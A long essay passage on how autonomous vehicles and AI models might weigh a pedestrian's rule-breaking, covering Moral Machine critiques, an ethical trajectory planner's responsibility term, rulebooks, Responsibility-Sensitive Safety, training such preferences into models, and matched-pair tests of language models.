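Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the Moral Machine's format creates apparent preferences for inequality. A visitor who has to choose whether a car kills a man or a woman cannot answer that gender should not matter. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, their participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status.

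Gender, age and status are personal features rather than conduct, so someone can consistently want a car to ignore them but consider whether a pedestrian crossed against a red signal. Bigman and Gray's result therefore weakens the case for using the Moral Machine's findings on those features, but it doesn't establish that people want equal treatment for jaywalkers.

The Moral Machine researchers defended their work in a reply in the same journal, *Nature*. Forcing people to choose does not by itself produce a consistent preference. As Awad and colleagues noted in their original paper, visitors could follow a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on. If everyone had done so, the AMCEs for age and legality would have been close to zero, because the software assigned the groups' positions at random.

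A forced choice can make a minority's preference look like the view of the whole public. Suppose 65 percent of people ignore the signal, and so spare the group crossing on green half the time, while the other 35 percent always spare that group. The group on green then survives in 67.5 percent of choices, and the AMCE is 0.35, in the middle of the range that Awad and colleagues found across countries. The results can therefore show a moderate preference for lawful pedestrians even if most people want the car to ignore the signal.

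This explanation works less well for age. With an AMCE of 0.49, at most about half of the choices can have come from people who ignored age, which is hard to reconcile with overwhelming support for ignoring it. Perhaps many people want cars to treat everyone equally but would still save the child if they had to choose. A designer would then have to decide whether the rule people endorse or the choice they make when forced to pick better reflects what they value.

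"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous when the groups differ in size. A car that disregards whether pedestrians obeyed the signal could minimize total expected harm, or it could toss a coin between one person and three, as some egalitarian philosophers recommend in the lifeboat case. Someone's choice of equal treatment between a man and a woman does not show which policy they would want when the groups differ in size.

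### How the law affects moral judgments

Public opinion about jaywalkers may partly reflect the traffic code. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), the legal scholar Bert Huang asked people about a different dilemma, in which a driverless car sacrifices its passenger to save more people. Telling them what the law required affected whether they thought the car's choice was moral.

If the same happens with jaywalking, a survey cannot provide independent support for the law. Legislators ban a type of crossing, people come to see those who do it as less deserving of protection, and a carmaker then cites this opinion to justify a responsibility discount. The car lobby's campaign for jaywalking ordinances would still influence whom people want cars to save. The correlation with the rule of law in the Moral Machine data fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that people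 who see others obey the rules expect more obedience. Researchers could use New York's new law as a natural test by checking whether New Yorkers become more willing to protect people who cross against the signal.

Pucci and Gagliardi summarize a series of experiments on self-driving cars in which participants made more utilitarian choices when they saw others do so. A government that published survey results before consulting the public could therefore change the answers it received.

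The law's influence doesn't make these judgments worthless. A law can draw people's attention to a good reason they had overlooked, such as that pedestrians who wait for the signal rely on others to do the same. Huang's finding is a problem mainly for anyone who treats majority opinion as a neutral measure of what is right. It would be useful to know whether people can give reasons for their view, and whether they keep it after learning that the law is different elsewhere.

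### Whether public opinion should guide design

The philosopher John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, attacked the Moral Machine in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He thinks the researchers want to find out what the public prefers and then treat that agreement as a moral license to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris denies that agreement can provide this license. A majority could vote for a rule that would rarely harm them, and people who have to cross illegally because their district has few crosswalks would have good reason to object.

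Awad and colleagues mostly make a more modest claim. They write that policymakers should know what the public thinks, but need not follow public opinion and should not treat the study's data as the final word. If citizens find the ethical principles of self-driving cars unacceptable, they may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and the lives that safer cars could save will be lost. However, Awad and colleagues also write that society could decide what is right and ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which is closer to the position Harris attacks.

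The argument from acceptance gives a regulator a sound practical reason to avoid an unpopular rule, but it does not show that the rule is wrong. It also depends on predicting how people will behave. Forced choices are so rare that few buyers may care how a car handles them, but a single widely reported death on a sidewalk could turn people against a policy they had supported in a survey. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once cars make such decisions and the victims are identifiable people.

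Several researchers who ran or studied the virtual-reality experiments also caution that experiments alone cannot settle how cars should behave. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to an earlier proposal by Sütfeld's team to program cars according to human moral judgments. Kallioinen and colleagues write that responses to simplified dilemmas "should not be the basis for legal or ethical regulations".

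Bergmann and colleagues propose a middle course based on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. They find no such agreement about sidewalks, because the German commission's rule protects people who did not create the risk, while most of their participants endangered the man on the sidewalk. Bergmann and colleagues consider the norm well justified but think the lack of experimental support raises questions about it. On their approach, the participants might change their minds on hearing that the people in the road had been reckless, or the commission might accept that being on a sidewalk should not protect one person if that means endangering seven others.

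*Goodness behind a wheel*, an article on moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations, mentions a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment. For jaywalking, experts could explain what a red signal does and doesn't show about a pedestrian's responsibility, and the public could then say how much that responsibility should count. This would avoid treating a quick choice between two drawings as a considered opinion, but someone would still have to decide what to do if the experts and the public disagreed.

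## Writing or training the preference into a system

Once someone has decided how much a pedestrian's conduct should count, engineers can write that decision into a vehicle's software as a formula or a set of rules, or train a model on examples until it makes the intended choices. A formula makes the responsibility discount visible, so outsiders can check it, but the formula can use only facts that the software can recognize. A trained model may cope with situations nobody anticipated, but nobody can look up its discount, and it may have learned something its developers didn't intend.

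### A planner that scores every path

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner with an explicit term for responsibility, designed by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich. The software first generates many trajectories, or paths the car could follow at particular speeds, and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user. It then sorts them into validity levels. The best level contains trajectories that are physically possible, avoid a collision and keep risk below a fixed maximum. Next, the software calculates a penalty for each trajectory in the best level available. The car starts to follow the one with the lowest penalty, and the software plans again a tenth of a second later.

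Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the spread of its predictions determines the collision probabilities. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, colliding at an angle α, the change for A is

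Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 meters per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 meters per second and the car's by about 0.5. The model does not include age or gender.

The cost function combines risk with delay and discomfort when valid trajectories exist, but includes only risk when none do. The sidewalk case has no valid trajectory, because the risk of both options far exceeds any plausible maximum.

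The risk cost has three terms besides responsibility. The first is the average risk per person, which ranks trajectories in the same order as total expected harm. The second, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The third, the worst-off term, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

### The responsibility term

The fourth term reduces the cost of risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Each person i has a number rᵢ that is at least 0 and less than 1. If the calculation includes n people and total risk has a weight w, the total-risk and responsibility terms together come to

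(w/n) × Σ Rᵢ − (w/n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ = (w/n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the risk to person i. This is a responsibility discount that can differ from person to person.

In the sidewalk case, n is 4. With w set to 1 and the other terms left out, the formula gives 1.5 × (1 − r)/4, or 0.375 × (1 − r), for staying in lane and 0.6/4, or 0.15, for swerving. The car takes the option with the lower value, and the two are equal at r = 0.6. At r = 0.5 the value for staying is about 0.19, so the car swerves, and at r = 0.7 it is about 0.11, so the car stays.

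This version of the formula comes from Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. The risk cost formula in the preprint of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* subtracts the total-risk term from itself instead of subtracting the responsibility term, which is evidently a misprint. The preprint also defines the responsibility term as a sum without dividing by n.

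In a working planner, the missing division could favor trajectories that put responsible people in more danger. With four people, the total-risk term gives each person's risk a coefficient of 0.25. If r is 0.6, subtracting the undivided responsibility term leaves −0.35, so more danger to a responsible person lowers a trajectory's score, and the planner picks the lowest score. Suppose the car stays in its lane and can either brake hard, which leaves each of the three people with a 0.5 probability of dying, or brake gently, which leaves each with 0.7. Hard braking scores 3 × 0.5 × (−0.35) = −0.525 and gentle braking scores −0.735, so the planner would brake gently, although this helps nobody. The coefficient turns negative whenever r is greater than 1/n, so with 20 road users in view, any r above 0.05 is enough.

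The designers instead wanted the planner never to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit to others. Geisslinger warns about this danger in the dissertation and removes it by dividing by n and keeping r below 1. The planner's code is public in *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, a repository from TUMFTM, the Munich institute where Geisslinger did this work. Anyone who adapts such a planner should run the braking example before trusting the responsibility term, because the mistake is much easier to see in the car's behavior than in the formula.

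### How the other terms change the discount

Even the corrected formula does not guarantee the exchange rate a designer intends, because the equality and worst-off terms do not depend on responsibility. Geisslinger chose the weights of the three other terms through an online survey that had no questions about responsibility. Participants picked between two ways of distributing risk over two imaginary people. The analysis covered 247 participants, most of them men and many of them German. On average, their answers gave total risk a weight of 53.5 percent, the worst-off term 34.7 percent and equality 11.7 percent.

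With these weights and only the four pedestrians in the calculation, the choice flips at a discount of about 0.57 instead of 0.6. The equality term counts slightly against swerving, because swerving concentrates all the risk on one person. The worst-off term makes no difference, since somebody could die either way.

Adding a passenger who is safe whatever the car does moves the flip point to about 0.64, and adding a large crowd of people in no danger moves it toward 0.86. Three people at risk form more unequal pairs with the safe people than one person at risk does, so staying in lane looks increasingly unequal as safe people are added. It is hard to think of a moral reason why safe onlookers should affect how much a jaywalker's conduct counts. A designer could avoid the problem by calculating the equality term only over people whose risk differs between the options.

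The discount also applies when the planner doesn't have to choose between people. In ordinary driving, the planner weighs risk against delay, so with r at 0.6 it accepts only 40 percent as much delay to protect a jaywalker as it would to protect anyone else from the same risk. It would therefore slow down less for someone crossing alone on red, even though no rule-follower benefits. Geisslinger wants responsibility to matter when risk has to be divided between people, but the formula also applies it when trading risk against the passengers' time.

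One remedy suggested by the validity levels is to apply the discount only when no valid trajectory is left. The car would then treat a lone jaywalker like anyone else as long as it could keep risk within the permitted maximum. Rule-followers would get no extra protection in small everyday decisions, such as where the car drives within its lane. That tradeoff seems reasonable, because most of the harm a discount could do to jaywalkers would also come from those decisions.

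### Reachable sets

To assign r, the planner determines who would be responsible for a predicted collision by using each road user's reachable set, the area that the person could physically and lawfully reach by a given moment. If the collision lies inside someone's reachable set, the planner does not hold that person responsible. If it lies outside, either the collision cannot happen or the person would have to break a rule to be there, and in the second case the planner holds them responsible.

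A pedestrian facing a red signal can lawfully go only as far as the curb. A collision in the car's lane is therefore outside the reachable sets of the three people in the road, while a collision on the sidewalk is inside the reachable set of the person walking there. The test gives the expected answer in this case, and a car can apply it without knowing anything about anyone's character.

But the planner detects violations, which are not the same as responsibility. Under Kauppinen's conditions, responsibility also depends on whether people could foresee the danger and had a reasonable alternative. A child running into the street after a ball is outside the lawful area. So is a wheelchair user going around a blocked sidewalk, if the local code makes no exception. The planner's designers acknowledge that someone who runs into the street to escape a pursuer differs from someone who does so carelessly,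 and they accept that a car will often lack the information to tell them apart.

Sometimes the missing information is about another vehicle. In an example from Geisslinger, a driver reacts to a second car that the automated vehicle's sensors do not detect. The automated vehicle may then classify that driver as at fault for a sensible response. The legal part of the test can also be difficult. In New York, pedestrians may now cross mid-block if they yield, so where they may lawfully cross depends on how far away approaching traffic is.

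Breaking a rule is only one source of r in this planner. Motorized road users also receive a small r because of the mass and danger they bring into traffic, even if they drive perfectly. This resembles Kauppinen's view that careful drivers are slightly liable. In a conflict between a jaywalker and a law-abiding driver, both may therefore have a discount, and the result depends on their two r values. The designers suggest that running a red light should count for more than failing to signal, but otherwise leave the values to later research.

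### What the simulations left out

The Munich group tested its planner without the responsibility term in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The other road users in these simulations follow fixed paths whatever the car does. A simulated driver might roll slowly into the back of the automated car where a real one would brake, so it would make little sense to reduce the simulated driver's protection.

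Geisslinger compared several versions of the planner by adding up the harm from all simulated collisions. Total harm was 15.21 with the survey weights and 15.54 when the planner minimized only the automated car's own risk. Harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users was 1.50 with the survey weights and 3.41 with the self-protecting version. Minimizing total risk alone produced the lowest total, 14.90. Many scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the figures do not represent ordinary traffic. They are good evidence that changing the cost function can move harm from one group to another, even though the car's chosen paths hardly differed in any single scenario. They provide no evidence on whether a responsibility discount protects rule-followers or how much extra harm it causes.

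### Priorities instead of weights

Designers who want a constraint instead of a weight can use a rulebook, a set of prioritized rules, each with a measure of how badly an action violates it. Rulebooks were originally used to judge a vehicle's behavior after the fact. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adapts them to decisions a car must make before it knows what others will do.

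One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less. Designers choose a way of measuring risk for each rule and a threshold γ below which risk does not count:

violation = max(risk − γ, 0).

Suppose a car's highest rule is not to endanger rule-followers, with a threshold of 0.1 expected deaths, and its next rule is to minimize expected deaths overall. Swerving violates the highest rule by 0.5 expected deaths and staying does not violate it, so the car stays whether three people or 300 are standing in its lane. Without the threshold, tiny differences in risk to people on sidewalks would decide almost every maneuver.

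A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which a weighted sum cannot do. If the designers disagree about whether protecting rule-followers matters more than minimizing deaths, they can leave the two unranked, and staying and swerving then both count as optimal. This reflects the disagreement accurately, but the car still has to do something. In practice it would need a default, which the designers would have to justify separately.

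The choice of risk measure can change the exchange rate. Expected deaths are an average over all possible outcomes, while some measures count only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. If the three people's chances of dying are independent, staying in lane kills all three with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, so the worst 10 percent of outcomes all involve three deaths. After a swerve, the worst 10 percent all involve one death. By this measure, staying in lane is 3 times as harmful as swerving, instead of 2.5 times, and a responsibility discount would have to reach 0.67 instead of 0.6 to keep the car in its lane. A regulator who specifies a discount would therefore also have to specify the risk measure.

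Evans and colleagues restrict the car's options before comparing harms, using rules from an earlier thesis by Nelson de Moura. When every available action leads to a collision, the car must still obey the traffic code. It must also avoid endangering people who took no part in the interactions that led to the emergency. Banning the car from sidewalks in all situations is a simple way to ensure this. Among the remaining actions, the car should minimize the largest expected harm to any one person, as long as everyone else's expected harm stays below a danger threshold.

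All these designs keep the car in its lane in the sidewalk case. They produce different behavior when the sidewalk is empty, or when the two groups trade places, with the rule-follower crossing on green in the car's lane and the three rule-breakers in the next lane.

| Design | Sidewalk case | Sidewalk empty | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with r = 0.8 | Stay | Swerve | Swerve |
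| Rulebook with rule-followers first | Stay | Swerve | Swerve |
| de Moura's restrictions | Stay | Stay | Stay |

If the sidewalk is empty, a strict ban on using it adds 1.5 expected deaths and protects nobody. A rule against endangering people on the sidewalk would make more sense, although a designer might still prefer the ban if the car's sensors could miss someone stepping out of a doorway.

When the groups trade places, swerving would reduce the largest individual risk from 0.6 to 0.5. But it would expose three people to a risk of 0.5, which would surely exceed the danger threshold, so de Moura's third restriction keeps the car going straight towards the person who obeyed the signal. The restrictions therefore protect people outside the traffic conflict, and protect rule-followers only if they are among those people. Anyone who objects to swerving into three people to spare one may consider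 that an advantage.

### Avoiding blame

Another approach makes responsibility central without using it to divide risk. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. They start from the premise that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. RSS instead aims for a car that never causes an accident and drives carefully enough to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. If everyone drove by these rules, there would be no accidents.

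RSS specifies how a car can avoid being at fault, but not whom it should protect when a collision is inevitable. A car driving with due care is not to blame for hitting three people who step out in front of it, but it probably is to blame if it swerves and kills a person on the sidewalk. A company that cared only about blame would therefore keep its cars in lane however many people were in the way. It would be adopting a constraint for its own benefit, without arguing that the constraint is right. Geisslinger mentions early research suggesting that planners built solely on responsibility may prioritize avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

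Anyone who defines a reasonable mistake must again decide how to treat jaywalkers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle the parameters in RSS in discussion with regulators, and they hope to avoid driving so defensive that it blocks traffic. If stepping out in the middle of the block is a reasonable mistake on a street where everyone does it, cars must drive slowly enough there to stop. If it is not, they may drive faster and will not be at fault for hitting someone. Austrian courts make a similar decision when they limit how far drivers may trust children. The RSS parameters probably affect jaywalkers more than any discount would, because they determine how often a car can still stop.

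### Learning the weights from votes

All of these designs require someone to choose numbers or priorities. Evans and colleagues suggest first agreeing on the right answers to a set of standard cases, then looking for weights that reproduce them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, took a similar approach earlier with public opinion, using the choices of about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.

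The researchers fitted a simple model to each visitor's choices. The model scores each option by adding up weighted features, such as how many people of each type survive and whether they were crossing legally, and predicts that the visitor will usually pick the option with the higher score. The researchers then averaged the weights across all visitors. In a new dilemma, the system picks the option with the highest average score, which approximates the result of an election among all the visitors.

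Whether such a system can learn a responsibility discount depends on its features. Suppose each survivor adds 1 to the score, and a group crossing legally gets a bonus of 2.5 regardless of its size. One pedestrian crossing on green then scores 3.5 and beats three crossing on red, but ten crossing on green score 12.5 and lose to 13 crossing on red. A discount would apply the same exchange rate to groups of any size, so at 3.5 to 1, ten people crossing on green would beat up to 34 crossing on red. To learn a discount, the model needs to count the people crossing illegally and weight them separately.

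Averaging also hides disagreement, as it does in the Moral Machine's published results. The system would learn weights for age and gender, which German rules forbid, so designers would have to remove those weights before using it. The Moral Machine's visitors did not know why anybody had crossed on red, so a system cannot learn from their votes to distinguish reckless people from unlucky ones.

### Training on choices computed from a formula

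Developers can also use a formula to work out the right choice in many cases, then fine-tune a model on the results, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. They produced two versions, one based on a purely self-interested agent and one based on *homo moralis*, an agent that also considers what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

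In its usual form, *homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if everyone acted the same way,

where κ is a number from 0 to 1. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 5 for defecting against someone who cooperates. Against a cooperative partner, defecting is worth 5 × (1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, and cooperating is worth 3. A player whose κ is above 0.5 therefore cooperates. Lu and colleagues solved games of this kind for each type of agent and trained the model on the reasoning as well as the answers.

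The effects carried over to questions about cars, which the training games did not involve. Both versions approved of self-driving cars that save more lives. The self-interested version was less willing to buy such a car when family members might be at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was inside. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a preference into a model with a modest number of examples. But the result concerned how many lives a car saves and who its passengers are, so it is weak evidence that a preference for giving less weight to pedestrians who broke the rules would transfer equally well. Lu and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning failed to produce humanlike choices that generalized, even in a simple game about requesting money.

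To teach a discount this way, a developer would write many dilemmas, multiply the risk to each rule-breaker by 1 − r, add up the risks for each option and train the model to prefer the option with the lower total. The choice of dilemmas determines how precisely the model can learn r. Suppose the intended discount is 0.6, everyone faces the same risk, and the examples only ask the model to choose between saving one rule-follower and saving either one rule-breaker or five. The model should save the rule-follower over one rule-breaker, but save five rule-breakers over the rule-follower. Any discount above 0 and below 0.8 gives those answers, so the model might learn to count one rule-follower as equal to 1.1 rule-breakers, or to 4.9.

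Adding cases with two and three rule-breakers narrows the range of possible discounts. At a discount of 0.6, two rule-breakers count as 0.8 of a person, which is less than one rule-follower, while three count as 1.2, which is more. Only discounts between 0.5 and about 0.67 fit all four answers. Varying the probabilities of harm as well as the numbers of people would narrow the range further and keep the model from learning to compare headcounts while ignoring risk.

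### Training on principles and reasons

Examples alone do not show a model why an answer is right, so developers can instead give it a written principle, explain the reasons for it, and train the model to apply it. Lu and colleagues compare their method to deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024 that trains language models to reason from written safety policies before they answer. Those policies mainly concern requests a model should refuse, but developers could use the same technique for a principle about dividing risk.

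The reasons can make a large difference in situations the model wasn't trained on. For example, an AI system might help dispatch rescue boats in a flood. One boat can reach either a man who ignored an evacuation order or a woman who stayed in a district the authorities had declared safe, who are in equal danger. A model that had learned only to protect people who follow rules would put the woman first, and might do so whatever the man's circumstances.

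If the stated reason for the principle were liability, the model's answer would depend on whether the man could have left. He would keep his full claim if he had no car and no bus came. If the reason were reliance, the model would favor the woman because she had trusted an official assurance, and the man's motives would hardly matter. If the reason were incentives, the answer would depend on whether future residents would hear about the policy and be able to act on it. If the reason were desert, the answer would depend on how blameworthy the man was, and this may be the reason developers least want a machine to apply to strangers.

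Developers therefore have to answer the philosophical question themselves instead of writing a vague principle and leaving the answer to the model. "People who follow the rules deserve more protection" and "people who knowingly create a danger should bear more of it" would both keep a car in its lane in the sidewalk case. In other cases, only the second could give a car's own passengers less protection because they chose to travel.

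A written principle also conveys numbers poorly. "Somewhat more protection" could mean an exchange rate of 1.2 or 10. It seems best to combine the two methods, using reasons to explain when conduct matters and computed examples to set how much it matters.

### What a model may learn instead

The most obvious error is for the model to learn that rule-breakers matter less in general. If a training set consists entirely of forced choices in which rule-breakers get less weight, it has no examples showing that the discount applies only to forced choices. The model might then pass too close to a pedestrian crossing alone on red, or give worse help to a tenant who is behind on the rent. It might even learn that harm to rule-breakers is good in itself, the trained equivalent of the negative coefficient in the planner.

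Developers can reduce these risks by including cases in which the discount should make no difference:

- One person is crossing on red, nobody else is near, and the car can brake hard or gently. It should brake hard.
- Two people are on the sidewalk, and one of them has an unpaid fine. Both should count equally.
- Three people are crossing because a broken signal misled them. They should keep their full weight.
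- Someone who admits to jaywalking asks for medical advice. The answer should be as good as anyone else's.

The first case rules out a preference for harming rule-breakers, because braking gently benefits no one. The other cases distinguish being responsible for the present danger from having a bad record, making an innocent mistake, or doing something unrelated to the request.

A model can also learn to recognize rule-breaking by the wrong signs. In the two districts described earlier, residents make 5 percent and 50 percent of their crossings illegally because crosswalks are much farther apart in the second. If both districts have the same number of crossings, about 91 percent of the illegal ones happen in the second. A model that often cannot see the traffic signal could do fairly well in training by using the buildings to tell which district it is in. With a discount of 0.6, it would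 give everyone in the second district a weight of about 0.7, including people who cross legally, and everyone in the first about 0.97, including people who cross on red.

A correctly applied discount produces the same averages, so a developer who compared only the averages would not notice the difference. But the people affected would have a much stronger complaint under the learned rule, because poor people would lose protection based on where they live, even if they obeyed every rule. Under the correct rule, residents of the second district can at least keep their full protection by walking to a crosswalk.

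Disability can become a proxy in the same way. Someone who walks slowly may step out on green and still be in the road when the signal turns red. If the training data are still images labeled by the color of the signal when each image was taken, slow walkers will appear to break the rules far more often than they do. The labels should record the signal when the person left the curb. Similarly, if wheelchair users often have to go into the road to get around obstacles, a model may learn to associate the wheelchair itself with being in the wrong place and apply the discount even at a crosswalk.

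Balanced training data can help. If half of the illegal crossings and half of the legal ones come from each district, the buildings no longer predict who broke a rule. Developers can balance the data for walking speed and wheelchair use in the same way, and can use matched pairs of cases to check whether the system still relies on the proxy.

For cars, developers can go further and separate recognizing a violation from deciding what to do about it. One component would estimate the probability that each pedestrian stepped out against the signal, and an explicit formula would apply the discount to that estimate. The first component could still be biased, but engineers could compare its estimates with recordings of what people did in each district. A language model that gives advice in ordinary text doesn't separate these steps, so its developers must rely more on the choice of training examples.

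## Testing whether a system has the preference

A developer who has trained a model on examples with a discount of 0.6 still has to check whether the model learned that discount. A regulator may have to do so without seeing the code or the training data. Either can give the system many pairs of choices that differ only in whether someone obeyed a rule, and see whether its answers change.

### Building matched pairs

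In each test scene, a car whose brakes have failed approaches a crosswalk divided by a traffic island. One person is crossing on green in one lane, and a group of N people is crossing in the other, all at the same risk. The group has a green signal in half the scenes and a red one in the rest. If the system spares the group when it crosses on green but spares the single person when the group crosses on red, the signal must be the reason, since nothing else differs.

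The two groups should trade places in half of the scenes, so that reluctance to swerve isn't mistaken for a preference between them. Language models may be especially reluctant to swerve. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave 15 older models a questionnaire on utilitarian ethics. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4's average agreement with statements that accept harming some people for a greater good was 2.04, compared with 3.31 for the public.

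The scenes should also vary N and whether the N people could have foreseen the danger. For example, a bend in the road could hide the car from them in some scenes. Using five values of N, two signals, two positions and two levels of foreseeability gives 40 scenes.

Small changes in presentation can affect a model's answers as much as the content does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the same car dilemmas in 16 formats, which varied details such as the order of the options and whether they were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" or "Case 1" and "Case 2". The model gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6 percent of the dilemmas. A tester should therefore show every scene with the options in both orders and under several labels. The tester should also start a new conversation for each scene, because a model that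 sees both versions of a pair may adjust one answer to match the other.

### Reading off the exchange rate

The table gives invented results for a system whose answers don't depend on whether the car swerves. It shows how often the system spared the single person, and each percentage is based on 100 answers. The N people could foresee the danger in every scene.

| People in the other lane (N) | They cross on green | They cross on red |
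|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 4% | 26% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% |

With one person in each lane, changing the other person's signal to red raises the odds of sparing the rule-follower from 1:1 to 9:1. With everyone on green, increasing N from one to three lowers those odds from 1:1 to 1:9. Breaking the rule therefore has the same effect on the choice as dividing the size of the group by three, so the exchange rate is 3 and the responsibility discount is about 0.67.

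A logistic model, which is a standard way to analyze choices between two options, uses all ten percentages at once:

ln(odds of sparing the single person) = α + γR + δS − β ln N.

Here R is 1 if the N people crossed on red and 0 if they crossed on green. S is 1 if staying in lane spares the single person and −1 if swerving does. Ignoring the swerving term, the system is undecided, with even odds, at N = e^(α/β) when the group crosses on green and at N = e^((α+γ)/β) when it crosses on red. Dividing the second value by the first gives the exchange rate, e^(γ/β). The invented data give β = 2 and γ = 2.2, so the rate is e^1.1, or about 3. With 1,000 independent answers, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 2.5 to 3.6.

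Suppose the system is also biased against swerving, with δ = 0.7. It switches at 4.3 rule-breakers when staying in lane protects the rule-follower, and at 2.1 when protecting the rule-follower requires swerving. Someone who tested only the first layout, the one in the sidewalk case, would report an exchange rate of 4.3 and attribute all of it to the signal.

The formula assumes that the system gives rule-breakers a lower weight, so a tester should look at the raw percentages before fitting it. If the system used legality only as a tie-breaker, the two columns would differ only at N = 1. If it followed a constraint instead, the right-hand column would stay near 100 percent no matter how large N became. The fitted number would be meaningless in both cases.

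Testing a vehicle planner that always makes the same choice in the same scene requires no statistics. The tester can raise the number of rule-breakers, N, until the planner switches, or keep one person in each lane and raise the rule-breaker's risk instead. It is worth doing both because the results can differ. If the planner squares probabilities, an exchange rate of 4 measured in people will look like 2 measured in risk.

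### Cases that tell the reasons apart

An exchange rate of 3 does not show why the system favors rule-followers. A tester can find out by putting one ordinary pedestrian on the sidewalk and two people of a particular kind in danger elsewhere, all at equal risk. A system that gives the two people full weight should spare them. A system that discounts each of them by more than half should spare the pedestrian. The table shows how much weight the two people should get under a rule that considers only legality and under each of the four reasons.

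| The two people | Legality alone | Desert | Liability | Reliance | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross on red because a branch hides the signal | Less | Full | Full | Less | Full |
| Step out on green, reading their phones, in front of a car that is plainly not stopping | Full | Less | Less | Full | Less |
| Cross on red knowingly, a year after a law let cars use sidewalks in emergencies | Less | Less | Less | Full | Less, if people hear of it |
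| Small children who run after a ball | Less | Full | Full | Less | Full |
| Reckless tourists on red who have never heard of the cars' policy | Less | Less | Less | Less | Full |
| Onlookers on another sidewalk who hope to see someone hit | Full | Less | Full | Full | Full |

When the signal is hidden, people break a rule without being responsible for the danger, as in Kauppinen's Lost Runners. The people reading their phones obeyed the signal but created a foreseeable risk. If protection is based on reliance, they still get full weight, because people crossing on a green signal may expect cars to stop.

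Changing the law removes the assurance that the pedestrian on the sidewalk relied on, but leaves the other two people just as careless. The new law permits cars to use the sidewalk but doesn't require them to. This matters because any law-abiding system would swerve if the law required it, regardless of how much weight it gave to the pedestrian's reliance on the law.

Children cannot respond to incentives and are neither blameworthy nor liable, so they produce the same row as the hidden signal. The tourists are needed to separate incentives from desert and liability, because they are careless adults whom the policy could not have deterred. A system designed around incentives might still refuse to exempt tourists because anyone could pretend to be one. The onlookers have created no danger and broken no rule, so only desert could count against them.

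*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists five factors that normally increase blame: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, practical control and obligation. Further test cases could change one factor at a time to show which of them affect the choice. The paper also describes finding the internal activity associated with a factor, strengthening it and checking whether the model assigns more blame. A tester with access to the model's internals could use the same method to study choices about whom to save.

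A system may act on several reasons at once, so the logistic model can include a separate term for each feature. Suppose β is 2, breaking the rule adds 0.4, and being able to foresee the danger adds 1.8. Breaking the rule then multiplies the exchange rate by 1.2 and foreseeability multiplies it by 2.5, for a combined rate of 3. This system's choices depend mainly on responsibility, even if its developer described the preference as one about traffic law.

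### What language models choose in Moral Machine dilemmas

Researchers have not yet run this whole design on language models, but they have repeatedly given them the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology began this work with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The abstract of *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* reports that the models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though the strength of those preferences differed.

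bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models and reported how strongly many of them favored people crossing legally. The table converts their AMCEs for legality into the share of choices in which the lawful group survived.

| Who chose | AMCE for legality | Lawful group spared |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine visitors | 0.3 to 0.4 | 65 to 70% |
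| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 0.7 | 85% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 to January 2024 | About 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Most GPT-4o versions | 0.8 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 85% |
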